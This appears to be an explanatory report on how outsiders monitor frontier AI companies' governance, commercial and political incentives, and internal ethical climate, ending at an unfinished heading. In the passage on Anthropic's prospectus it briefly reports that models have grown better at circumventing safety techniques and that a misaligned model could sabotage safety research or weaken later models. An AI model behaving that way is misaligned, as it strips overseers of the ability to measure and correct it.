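# Monitoring the governance, incentives and ethical climate of AI development

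## What does it mean to monitor AI development?

Monitoring AI development means regularly gathering and reporting evidence about how companies that build advanced artificial intelligence make decisions, whether they keep their promises, and what pressures they face. A monitor is any body that does this work, with or without legal powers. Some monitors are part of government, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models. Others are watchdogs, which are outside both government and industry and publish their findings to hold companies to account. University researchers, journalists, auditors, investors and employees who speak out also supply evidence, though monitoring is not the main job of many of them.

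The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts their number in the United States at five to ten and says their systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build.

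### The model, the developer and its surroundings

An outsider who monitors AI development watches the companies that build AI and the investors, customers, competitors, lobbyists and governments whose money and rules shape what those companies can do. Watching a company means finding out how it makes decisions, for instance who chose a release date and who could have stopped the release. Testing what a model can do, such as write working code for a cyberattack or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, is a separate technical discipline. Model tests are part of monitoring AI development only when they reveal how a company is run, as when it skips a test it had promised.

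The case for monitoring AI companies, even though their models are what might do harm, rests partly on a failed California bill. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a rough proxy for high capability. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves when it has more time to compute an answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The threshold had become outdated within months, but the company that needed monitoring had not changed.

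Some hazards can also arise without a model being released. A developer can use a dangerous system internally, or fail to prevent its theft. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole organisation by a test of one component. Monitoring at the company level has limits too. It works poorly for open-weight models because anyone can download and alter them, which spreads responsibility across many parties. It can also turn into box-ticking, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026).

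Government policy on AI has changed quickly. *State of AI Governance, 2025*, an annual survey by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, reports that pressure from industry and some member states to delay parts of the EU's AI Act led to the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify the act. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. By August 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) was reporting that his administration regularly prevented releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria. If so, outsiders can no longer assume that a company holding back a model chose to do so.

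### Governance, incentives and ethical climate

Governance means who, inside a company or with authority over it, can make, block or reverse decisions, and under what rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, describes how NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also trains models, gives each model a risk score from one to five. If a model scores four, the head of the business unit must approve a detailed risk assessment. If it scores five, an independent committee must approve the assessment. A monitor would want to know who appoints that committee and whether it has ever refused approval.

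Incentives are the commercial, career and political rewards and penalties that influence a company's decisions. Anthropic used to have a policy that required it to slow down if a model reached certain danger levels before the matching safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, later said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, along with Karnofsky's view that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls under that pressure.

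Karnofsky was explaining why Anthropic had dropped the commitment, so he had a reason to stress the difficulties it caused. The mechanism is still plausible. A firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who neither made nor bought it.

Ethical climate is employees' shared sense of what conduct their organisation expects and rewards, including whether it is safe to object. Suppose a manager wants a safety team to approve a model before its tests are complete, so that a launch can go ahead. Brundage and colleagues list pressure for premature sign-off as one of the conflicts of interest that arise when a developer assesses itself. Whether the team gives way probably depends a good deal on what its members believe happened to the last person who refused. *Open Problems in AI Incident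 Governance* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees can raise safety concerns through three main channels, one of them anonymous. These channels are part of the company's governance, but describing them doesn't show whether staff trust them, which is a matter of ethical climate.

### Monitoring, auditing, regulation and enforcement

People use these four words loosely. Two questions help to keep them apart: what information can the body obtain, and what can it compel?

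Monitoring needs no special powers. For example, a researcher can monitor developers by reading their websites every week and publishing the changes. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by someone qualified to judge them. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an outside body with access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues divide auditing into verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. Auditors see more than watchdogs do, but can seldom compel developers to do anything. Developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

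Regulation sets legally binding rules, which may include a duty to disclose. Enforcement is the use of legal power against a company that breaks them, through a fine, an order or a ban on sale. A government body does not have these powers just because it is official. The UK institute, for example, had only an agreement to rely on for access to AI systems. Four leading developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety to open their systems to testing before release, but in late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

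States can also have authority but lack information. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from a China-based international organisation, covers public evidence from 24 countries up to August 2026. Most of the countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A rule may also cover only a developer's paperwork. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* complains that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

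Monitors differ, then, both in how they come by their evidence and in what can follow from it.

| Access | Who relies on it | What they can see | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Watchdogs, academic researchers, investors, public observatories | Company policies, test reports, financial filings, lobbying records | Publicity; market reaction if investors or customers act on the findings |
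| Leaks | Journalists, and the insiders who talk to them | Internal messages, accounts of meetings and disputes | Publicity; sometimes an official inquiry |
| Negotiated access | Auditors, government institutes without legal powers | Unreleased models, internal records, staff interviews, as far as the developer agrees | Private pressure to fix faults; market reaction if customers or insurers rely on the result |
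| Legal powers | Regulators, courts, legislative committees | Whatever the law obliges the company to hand over | Sanction, such as a fine or an order |

Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessment of AI relies on public information and on products that anyone can use, so it belongs in the first row. A monitor that cannot impose consequences itself can sometimes rely on another body to do so. For example, no watchdog can fine a company, but a regulator may do so after reading the watchdog's report.

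### What companies put on the record

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company is not legally required to make. In 2023 the White House secured eight such commitments from leading AI companies, including on adversarial testing and the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Breaking a commitment carried no penalty, and nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on what they had published themselves by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall and 17% on the security of model weights. A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no public proof. Because a company may have good reason not to disclose its defences against theft,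 the scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct.

A safety framework is more detailed. It is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given risk level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes OpenAI's framework as having two such levels. "High" covers models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and these need safeguards and security controls. "Critical" covers models that could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and there OpenAI is to halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Such policies have had some effect on practice. In 2025, several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models because tests had set off early warnings, or because the developers could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

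A framework covers a whole company, while the system card a developer publishes with a model reports that model's tests and safeguards. An outsider can compare the two to check whether the company ran the tests its framework called for and whether the results led to the measures it had promised. The Midas Project, the watchdog whose findings Gallagher describes, tracks both changes to these policies and apparent violations of them.

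### The Seoul commitments

Safety frameworks spread after the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai. Signatories without a safety framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

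In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies undertook to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. If they could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it at all. They also agreed to assign responsibilities internally and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking that they follow their own frameworks. The final sentence is particularly useful to monitors: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

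It is almost impossible to show that anyone has broken a general promise to act responsibly. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish a framework with particular contents by a particular date, so anyone could check whether it existed. By late 2025 there were twenty signatories, and eight of them, including all three Chinese ones, had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one, more than half of them during 2025.

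In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the contents of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

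The wording of these policies is a bigger obstacle for monitors than the scores. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as important as pausing development, and often could not tell who had the final say or a veto. Readers of such a policy may be unable to tell whether the company has followed it. The Seoul text also commits companies to public transparency except where disclosure would raise risks or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, but it appoints nobody to make that judgment. California's SB 53 has since made it a legal duty for large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

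### The developer holds the evidence

The companies being monitored write their own frameworks and system cards. They know what data they used, which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Some of this secrecy is legitimate because it protects trade secrets and makes models harder to attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on material a company had no licence to use.

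In many fields, outsiders can take their own measurements when a company doesn't disclose information, as when a pollution inspector samples a river. Nobody can do the equivalent with a leading AI model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Developers also use systems internally that are more capable than anything the public can try.

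The gap is even wider for decisions. Customers can query a released model but can't question the people who approved its release, and the company's published account rarely gives enough detail to show whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. The developer's surroundings are in some ways easier to observe, because the law requires lobbying disclosures, securities filings and court records regardless of what the developer would have chosen to publish.

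## How can the money and politics around AI companies be tracked?

US law requires companies and political committees to file public reports when they sell shares to the public, hire lobbyists or spend money on elections. Most tracking of the money around AI starts with these filings. Each covers one kind of transaction, so anyone following the money has to combine several and fill the gaps with company announcements, press reports and estimates.

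### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), on a form called an S-1. Investors can sue over false statements or important omissions in it, so it is more dependable than a press release. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026 and filed the public version on 26 October.

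Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who controls the company. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board. But the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the document.

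*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risk factors, which list what could hurt the business, fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warns investors about competition and regulation, but also about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. Some of the warnings concern its own operations. Its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into later models. Models have also got better at circumventing some safety techniques, which Anthropic says may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

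Readers disagreed about how candid this was. Nolan thought these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures any company had made before going public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. They were judging the prospectus by different standards. Few companies warn investors that their product might end humanity, but the prospectus is mild compared with the public statements of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of AI doing so at between 10% and 25%.

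A prospectus is also written for investors, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's has little about the risks to everyone else. Companies have a reason to list every hazard they can think of, because an investor who has read a warning will find it harder to sue. The inclusion of a risk is therefore good evidence that a company's lawyers thought it worth mentioning, but readers can't infer much from it about how likely the company thinks the risk is.

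The political warnings were based on events already under way. Anthropic told investors that its safety positions could bring "political backlash", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Axios, quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), took this to mean backlash from the Trump administration, which the filing does not name. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, according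 to Nolan. Monitors seldom have such a well-documented case of a company facing political consequences for a decision about how customers may use its models.

### Contracts, investors and staff shares

AI developers need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, and rent much of it under long contracts. Anthropic had announced more than $180 billion in compute commitments before its prospectus appeared, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a software vendor's analysis. Mowshowitz, working from the prospectus, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. New contracts and different ways of counting may explain part of the gap, but anyone who relied on the announcements would have badly underestimated how much revenue Anthropic needs. The amount it would still owe if it stopped developing new models for a year matters most for its conduct, and that amount depends on the terms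 of each contract.

Epoch AI, a research institute, uses company statements, press reports, chip sales and satellite images of data centres to estimate compute and revenue across the industry, including for companies that publish no accounts. A company's prospectus offers a rare chance to check these estimates against audited figures.

Announcements of funding rounds identify a developer's large investors, some of which are also its suppliers. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, another vendor's page, reports that Amazon, which sells Anthropic cloud computing, has committed up to $33 billion to the company, part of it conditional on milestones. The chipmakers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix have invested too. Announcements rarely spell out the conditions attached to an investment. The prospectus shows that one class of non-voting shares belongs mainly to "strategic business partners", so such a partner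 would have to exert its influence through contracts rather than stockholder votes.

The US government publishes details of most of its unclassified contracts, including the agency and the amount. Classified work is missing, and a developer's name may not appear if an agency gets the developer's model through another contractor. Palantir, for example, builds AI platforms for government agencies, including in defence (Campaign Legal Center, *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation*, 2026).

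Staff shares are probably the commercial incentive closest to everyday decisions, since an employee who argues for delaying a launch may be arguing against their own financial interest. A prospectus lists the holdings of executives and major shareholders, but it doesn't show what an ordinary engineer or safety researcher stands to lose.

### How commercial pressure becomes a governance decision

Financial records can show that a company would lose a great deal by pausing, but not whether this affected anyone's judgment. Outsiders need to hear from someone involved in the decisions to learn that. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the fullest account of the pressure he felt at Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities.

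Staff generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers once models reached the next danger levels. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that this would happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the business so tightly that the effect would be similar. In practice, declaring that a model had reached one of those levels therefore meant deciding that Anthropic would stop while its competitors continued.

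The declaration was also a matter of judgment. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that a risk is low but can't show that it is high. Anthropic entered it in May 2025, when it activated stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out a particular risk. More than nine months later, after much work, including a randomized controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When evidence is this ambiguous, honest people can talk themselves into the answer that burdens the company least.

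Anthropic relieved the pressure in February 2026 by rewriting the policy to remove the implied promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, lists the bad incentive among the company's justifications, along with the fear that less responsible developers would take the lead.

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said the change broke a meaningful promise. Another pointed out that Amodei was due to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares, as was Karnofsky through his marriage to Anthropic's president. That is a reason to trust some parts of Karnofsky's account more than others. He is fairly believable when he says commercial stakes weighed on Anthropic's safety assessments, because this reflects badly on the company. His view that nobody made an unreasonable call deserves less weight, because he is judging his own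 colleagues.

He also describes the policy pushing the company towards safety. Anthropic had publicly set out to make its models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, in areas such as biological weapons. This needed help from busy people in many departments, and Karnofsky thinks they gave it largely because everyone knew the goal was public and had the leadership's support. He thinks this case was different because the target was achievable.

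### Lobbying reports and consultations

Companies that lobby the US federal government report every quarter how much they spent, which issues and bills they raised, and which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. They don't have to disclose which side they took or which officials they met.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, similar to earlier years. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was outspending Nvidia by the second quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a further spike in the third quarter. Meta spent the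 most of any big technology firm in that quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

These totals are easy to overinterpret. Google's covers search, advertising and everything else it lobbies about. Trade associations file their own reports, so a company's total leaves out the lobbying they do on its behalf. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted both and found that 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their associations spent $20 million between January and March. The sums are also tiny for firms of this size. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, so it took in more every half hour than it had spent on federal lobbying in six months. A rise in spending shows that a company is paying more attention to Washington, but not that it is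 getting its way.

Organisations that lobby EU institutions declare their yearly lobbying spending in broad bands in the EU's Transparency Register, and senior Commission officials publish their meetings with lobbyists. Monitors can therefore see which lobbyists met some officials, information that American reports omit, but the spending figures are self-declared and often a year old.

Unlike either system, responses to public consultations record what a company asked for, because it has to put its position in writing. In March 2025, for instance, OpenAI used its response to a White House consultation to request relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Companies know that anyone may read these submissions, and may make other requests in private.

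### Election money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It reports its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how two rival networks of super PACs dominated AI spending in the 2026 midterms. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company funded one, Leading the Future. The other, Public First, says it favours tighter regulation than its rival and received $1 million from Amodei. Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter campaign-finance law, also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the industry's largest political donors.

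Political money passes from donors to committees, sometimes on to other committees, and finally to advertisements, so the total depends on the stage at which it is counted. White warns users of *Tech Influence Watch*, a public tracker of crypto and AI money, not to add its headline figures together because they show the same money at different stages.

| Stage and period | What the figure covers | Amount |
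|---|---|---|
| Donations, to September 2026 | AI companies and leading individuals, to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors (Campaign Legal Center) | Over $180 million |
| Spending in the primaries | Leading the Future and Public First (Sledge) | $50.7 million |
| Spending on general-election races, to 26 October | Leading the Future only (Sledge) | $7.4 million |
| Spending over the whole campaign | AI and crypto super PACs combined (White) | $250 million |

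The last figure, from White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), is the only one that runs past election day. A final total for AI alone won't be available until the committees file later reports. Super PACs disclose their advertising within a day or two but their donors much more slowly. *Who funds MAGA INC.?* (2026), PaidForPolitics' tracker page on a pro-Trump committee, showed the committee's outside spending up to 29 November but its fundraising only up to 14 October. Americans therefore voted without knowing who had given to such committees in the last three weeks before the election.

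In a Democratic primary in New York, the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. He lost in June. The networks then became much more cautious, and Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers he interviewed thought the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become.

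Even so, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, as did their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White found that candidates backed by AI and crypto committees won the races that were never in doubt, but most of the committees' money in competitive races went to losers. This was not unusual, since only 44% of all outside money in the general election backed winners (PaidForPolitics, 2026, *Scorecard*). Win rates are also a poor measure of influence, because a legislator who watched what happened to Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, and no filing would record that decision.

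FEC reports also don't show how the committees tried to persuade voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns, using sources such as Google's public archive of political advertisements. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

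### One company and one bill

Anthropic's record on SB 53, the California transparency law, shows what a monitor can learn by comparing a company's statements with its spending.

Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, contrasts this with its opposition to SB 1047, the stronger bill that the governor vetoed. But Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 in July 2024, and in August, after legislators had made some of them, it wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A monitor who missed the August letter would see a company that resists strong bills and endorses weak ones, whereas the letter makes Anthropic look more like a company bargaining over details.

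Federal lobbying reports are little help in tracking how an AI company lobbied on SB 53, because it is a California law. The state keeps its own lobbying register, in which companies list the bills they lobbied on but not their position on each bill or how much they spent on it.

The political donations are at least consistent with the endorsement. Besides Amodei's gift to Public First, Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with that network, on condition that the money not go towards elections. The effect of this condition is hard to assess from outside, since a restricted gift can free a group's other money for campaigning.

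Anthropic's spending therefore matches its public statements, with no sign of hypocrisy. A conflict between them, such as endorsing the bill while funding attacks on its author, would have been much stronger evidence. The match doesn't show why Anthropic supported the bill. Anthropic already had the kind of safety framework that SB 53 requires, and Karnofsky himself observes that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do. The law required little new from Anthropic and may have put more of a burden on its rivals, but a company that sincerely wanted regulation would have supported it too.

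### Academic studies and investor coalitions

Academic researchers have tried to describe the forms of influence that leave no payment to trace. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping what policymakers regard as the problem. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, the category closest to what lobbying reports cover, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These are informed opinions and don't measure how much of the influence succeeds, but they suggest that tracking only lobbying and donations will miss a good part of it.

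Investors can ask questions that a company feels obliged to answer. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks large companies on their social impact, coordinates a coalition of investors that presses technology firms to publish and carry out ethical AI principles. The coalition's members own shares, so they can meet executives and vote at annual meetings. This pressure works best at listed companies with dispersed ownership. At Anthropic, outside shareholders can't win an ordinary vote that the founders oppose.

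### Blind spots

Private companies are the largest gap in the commercial records. According to AllMind, no public document contained audited figures for Anthropic's growth or profit margins until it prepared to sell shares, although investors already valued it at hundreds of billions of dollars. Some developers are also part of larger groups. xAI, for example, now belongs to SpaceX. Google and Meta publish accounts, but these cover the whole business and don't show the finances of a single model.

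Nonprofits can spend on elections without naming their donors. The public knows about Anthropic's gift because Anthropic announced it. Shell companies can also obscure a super PAC's finances. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke FEC disclosure rules.

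Much informal contact also goes unrecorded. US law generally counts someone as a lobbyist only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive who occasionally calls a senator doesn't have to register.

Chinese developers are even harder to follow. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now publish accounts, but DeepSeek remains private. China has no public register of lobbying and no competitive national elections in which companies could fund candidates. Developers there deal with ministries and Communist Party bodies largely out of public view, so the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that a Chinese company faces no political pressure.

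## How can outsiders learn about the ethical climate inside an AI company?

No law makes AI companies report whether their engineers feel able to object to a launch. Researchers who study organisations usually learn this from anonymous staff surveys, but no independent, repeated survey appears to exist for frontier AI developers. Outsiders therefore rely on resignations, open letters, company policies and insiders who speak out.

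### How researchers measure ethical climate

Bart Victor and John Cullen, two management researchers, set out the most widely used theory of ethical climates in *The Organizational Bases of Ethical Work Climates* (1988). They classified climates by the standard people apply to a moral decision and by whose point of view they take. The standard can be egoism (what benefits us?), benevolence (what is best for the people affected?) or principle (what do the rules require?). The point of view can be the individual's, the organisation's or society's. Combining the three standards with the three points of view gives nine possible climates.

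| Standard | Individual | Organisation | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | Self-interest | Company profit | Efficiency |
| Benevolence | Friendship | Team interest | Social responsibility |
| Principle | Personal morality | Company rules and procedures | Laws and professional codes |

Victor and Cullen's questionnaire asks employees to rate statements about their workplace on a six-point scale from completely false to completely true. One statement is that people there are mostly out for themselves. Respondents describe what goes on around them rather than their own conduct, which makes honest answers easier. When they surveyed 872 employees of four firms, the answers fell into five groups instead of nine. For example, employees did not separate self-interest from company profit, a combination researchers now call an instrumental climate.

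In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño pooled three decades of research and found unethical choices more common in egoistic climates and less common in benevolent or principled ones. Much of this research relies on people's own reports of what they did or would do, often collected in the same questionnaire as their ratings of the climate, so it can't establish that climate caused the behaviour.

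The theory also needs adapting for AI companies. If staff believe the world will be safer if their company wins the race to build advanced AI, they could rate it highly on social responsibility and still treat a colleague who wants to delay a launch as an obstacle. A survey would therefore need separate questions about speaking up. Amy Edmondson's 1999 scale for psychological safety, the belief that a team won't punish people for taking interpersonal risks, includes statements on this, such as that members can bring up problems and tough issues.

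### What a survey of AI staff would need

Anonymity is hard to guarantee because the teams that matter most are small. If a survey reported results by team, seniority and length of service, a manager could work out who gave which answer. To prevent this, survey firms usually withhold results for groups below a minimum size, but that could omit the safety team's results altogether. Results from small groups are also less stable, since if ten people answer, one person changing their mind moves the result by ten percentage points.

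A representative sample of employees is also hard to get. An outsider who posts a survey link online will hear mostly from people with strong feelings about their employer. The company could supply a full staff list, but employees might then suspect it of tracking who replied. A reasonable compromise would be for an independent body to hold the list and never give the company individual answers. Even then, many respondents would own shares in the company and might hesitate to give answers that could lower its value.

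The survey would also have to ask staff the same questions regularly, because one set of results can't show whether a new chief executive, a rushed launch or a dismissal changed anything. The US government did this for years with its Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, which asked staff whether they could disclose a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal. It published the results by agency.

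Developers may well run internal surveys, but an outsider can't check questions and response rates that a company keeps to itself.

### Departures of safety staff

Outsiders can easily see that employees have resigned, but it is hard to tell why. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about those risks, and said that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was considered fit to publish. His account is direct testimony about the company's ethical climate, but he could not give the reasons for all of the resignations and only suspected that his former colleagues shared his worries.

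Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI two months after that interview. He complained of tightening limits on what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024), but he also thought he would be more persuasive outside the industry, where people would be less likely to dismiss his warnings as hype. He had shown drafts of his farewell post to Sam Altman, the chief executive. Outsiders who only count safety departures would record his as another protest, although his reasons were mixed.

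Tallies of resignations also lack a baseline. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026. To know whether this was unusual, a monitor would need the normal rate at which safety researchers leave, and the rate for other researchers at the same companies, whom rivals are also trying to hire. Professional networking profiles could supply a rough estimate. A falling rate wouldn't necessarily be good news, since the most critical people may already have left.

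The most widely read resignation so far came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. His letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and US lawmakers called for new rules in response. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of the New York City Council then invited him to testify. Press reports of his warning focused on the race to build more powerful AI and the danger of losing control of it. Someone can have those fears even at a company where everyone is free to voice them, so the letter's wide readership is poor evidence of what it is like to object at Anthropic.

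### Open letters

An open letter at least shows that several people share a concern. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which they complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories offered few details. Readers could not tell whether they had little to report or whether the agreements kept them from saying more.

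The number of signatures on a staff letter is a weak guide to what employees think. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many doubtless meant it, but they also stood to lose money if the company collapsed, and anyone who didn't sign risked standing out. An outsider may learn more from thirteen people who sign a letter against their employer's interests than from 700 who sign one supporting their boss.

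Fortune reported that nine former OpenAI employees were among more than 30 people who signed a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in the company's restructuring. The signatories objected to weakening the nonprofit's control of the company. The letter is evidence that some people who knew OpenAI well distrusted its plans, but it concerns governance, so outsiders can learn little from it about daily life there.

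### Policies, hotlines and gagging terms

OpenAI responded to the Right to Warn letter by mentioning its anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). It later published its policy on raising concerns. A monitor can read such a policy to see whether it covers contractors, who investigates a complaint against an executive, and whether it allows reports to a regulator. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full.

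The number of reports to a hotline is hard to interpret. If a company received only two reports in a year, its staff might have had few complaints, or they might not have trusted the hotline. Figures on how long investigations took, how many led to a change and how many of the people who made reports were still employed a year later would be more useful, but companies rarely publish them.

Contracts also limit what staff can tell outsiders. A confidentiality agreement bars someone from revealing private information, whereas a non-disparagement agreement bars criticism, even when it is based on public facts. In 2024 Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement on leaving OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch,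 2026). The earlier silence of departing staff may therefore have reflected financial pressure rather than contentment.

### What whistleblower laws protect

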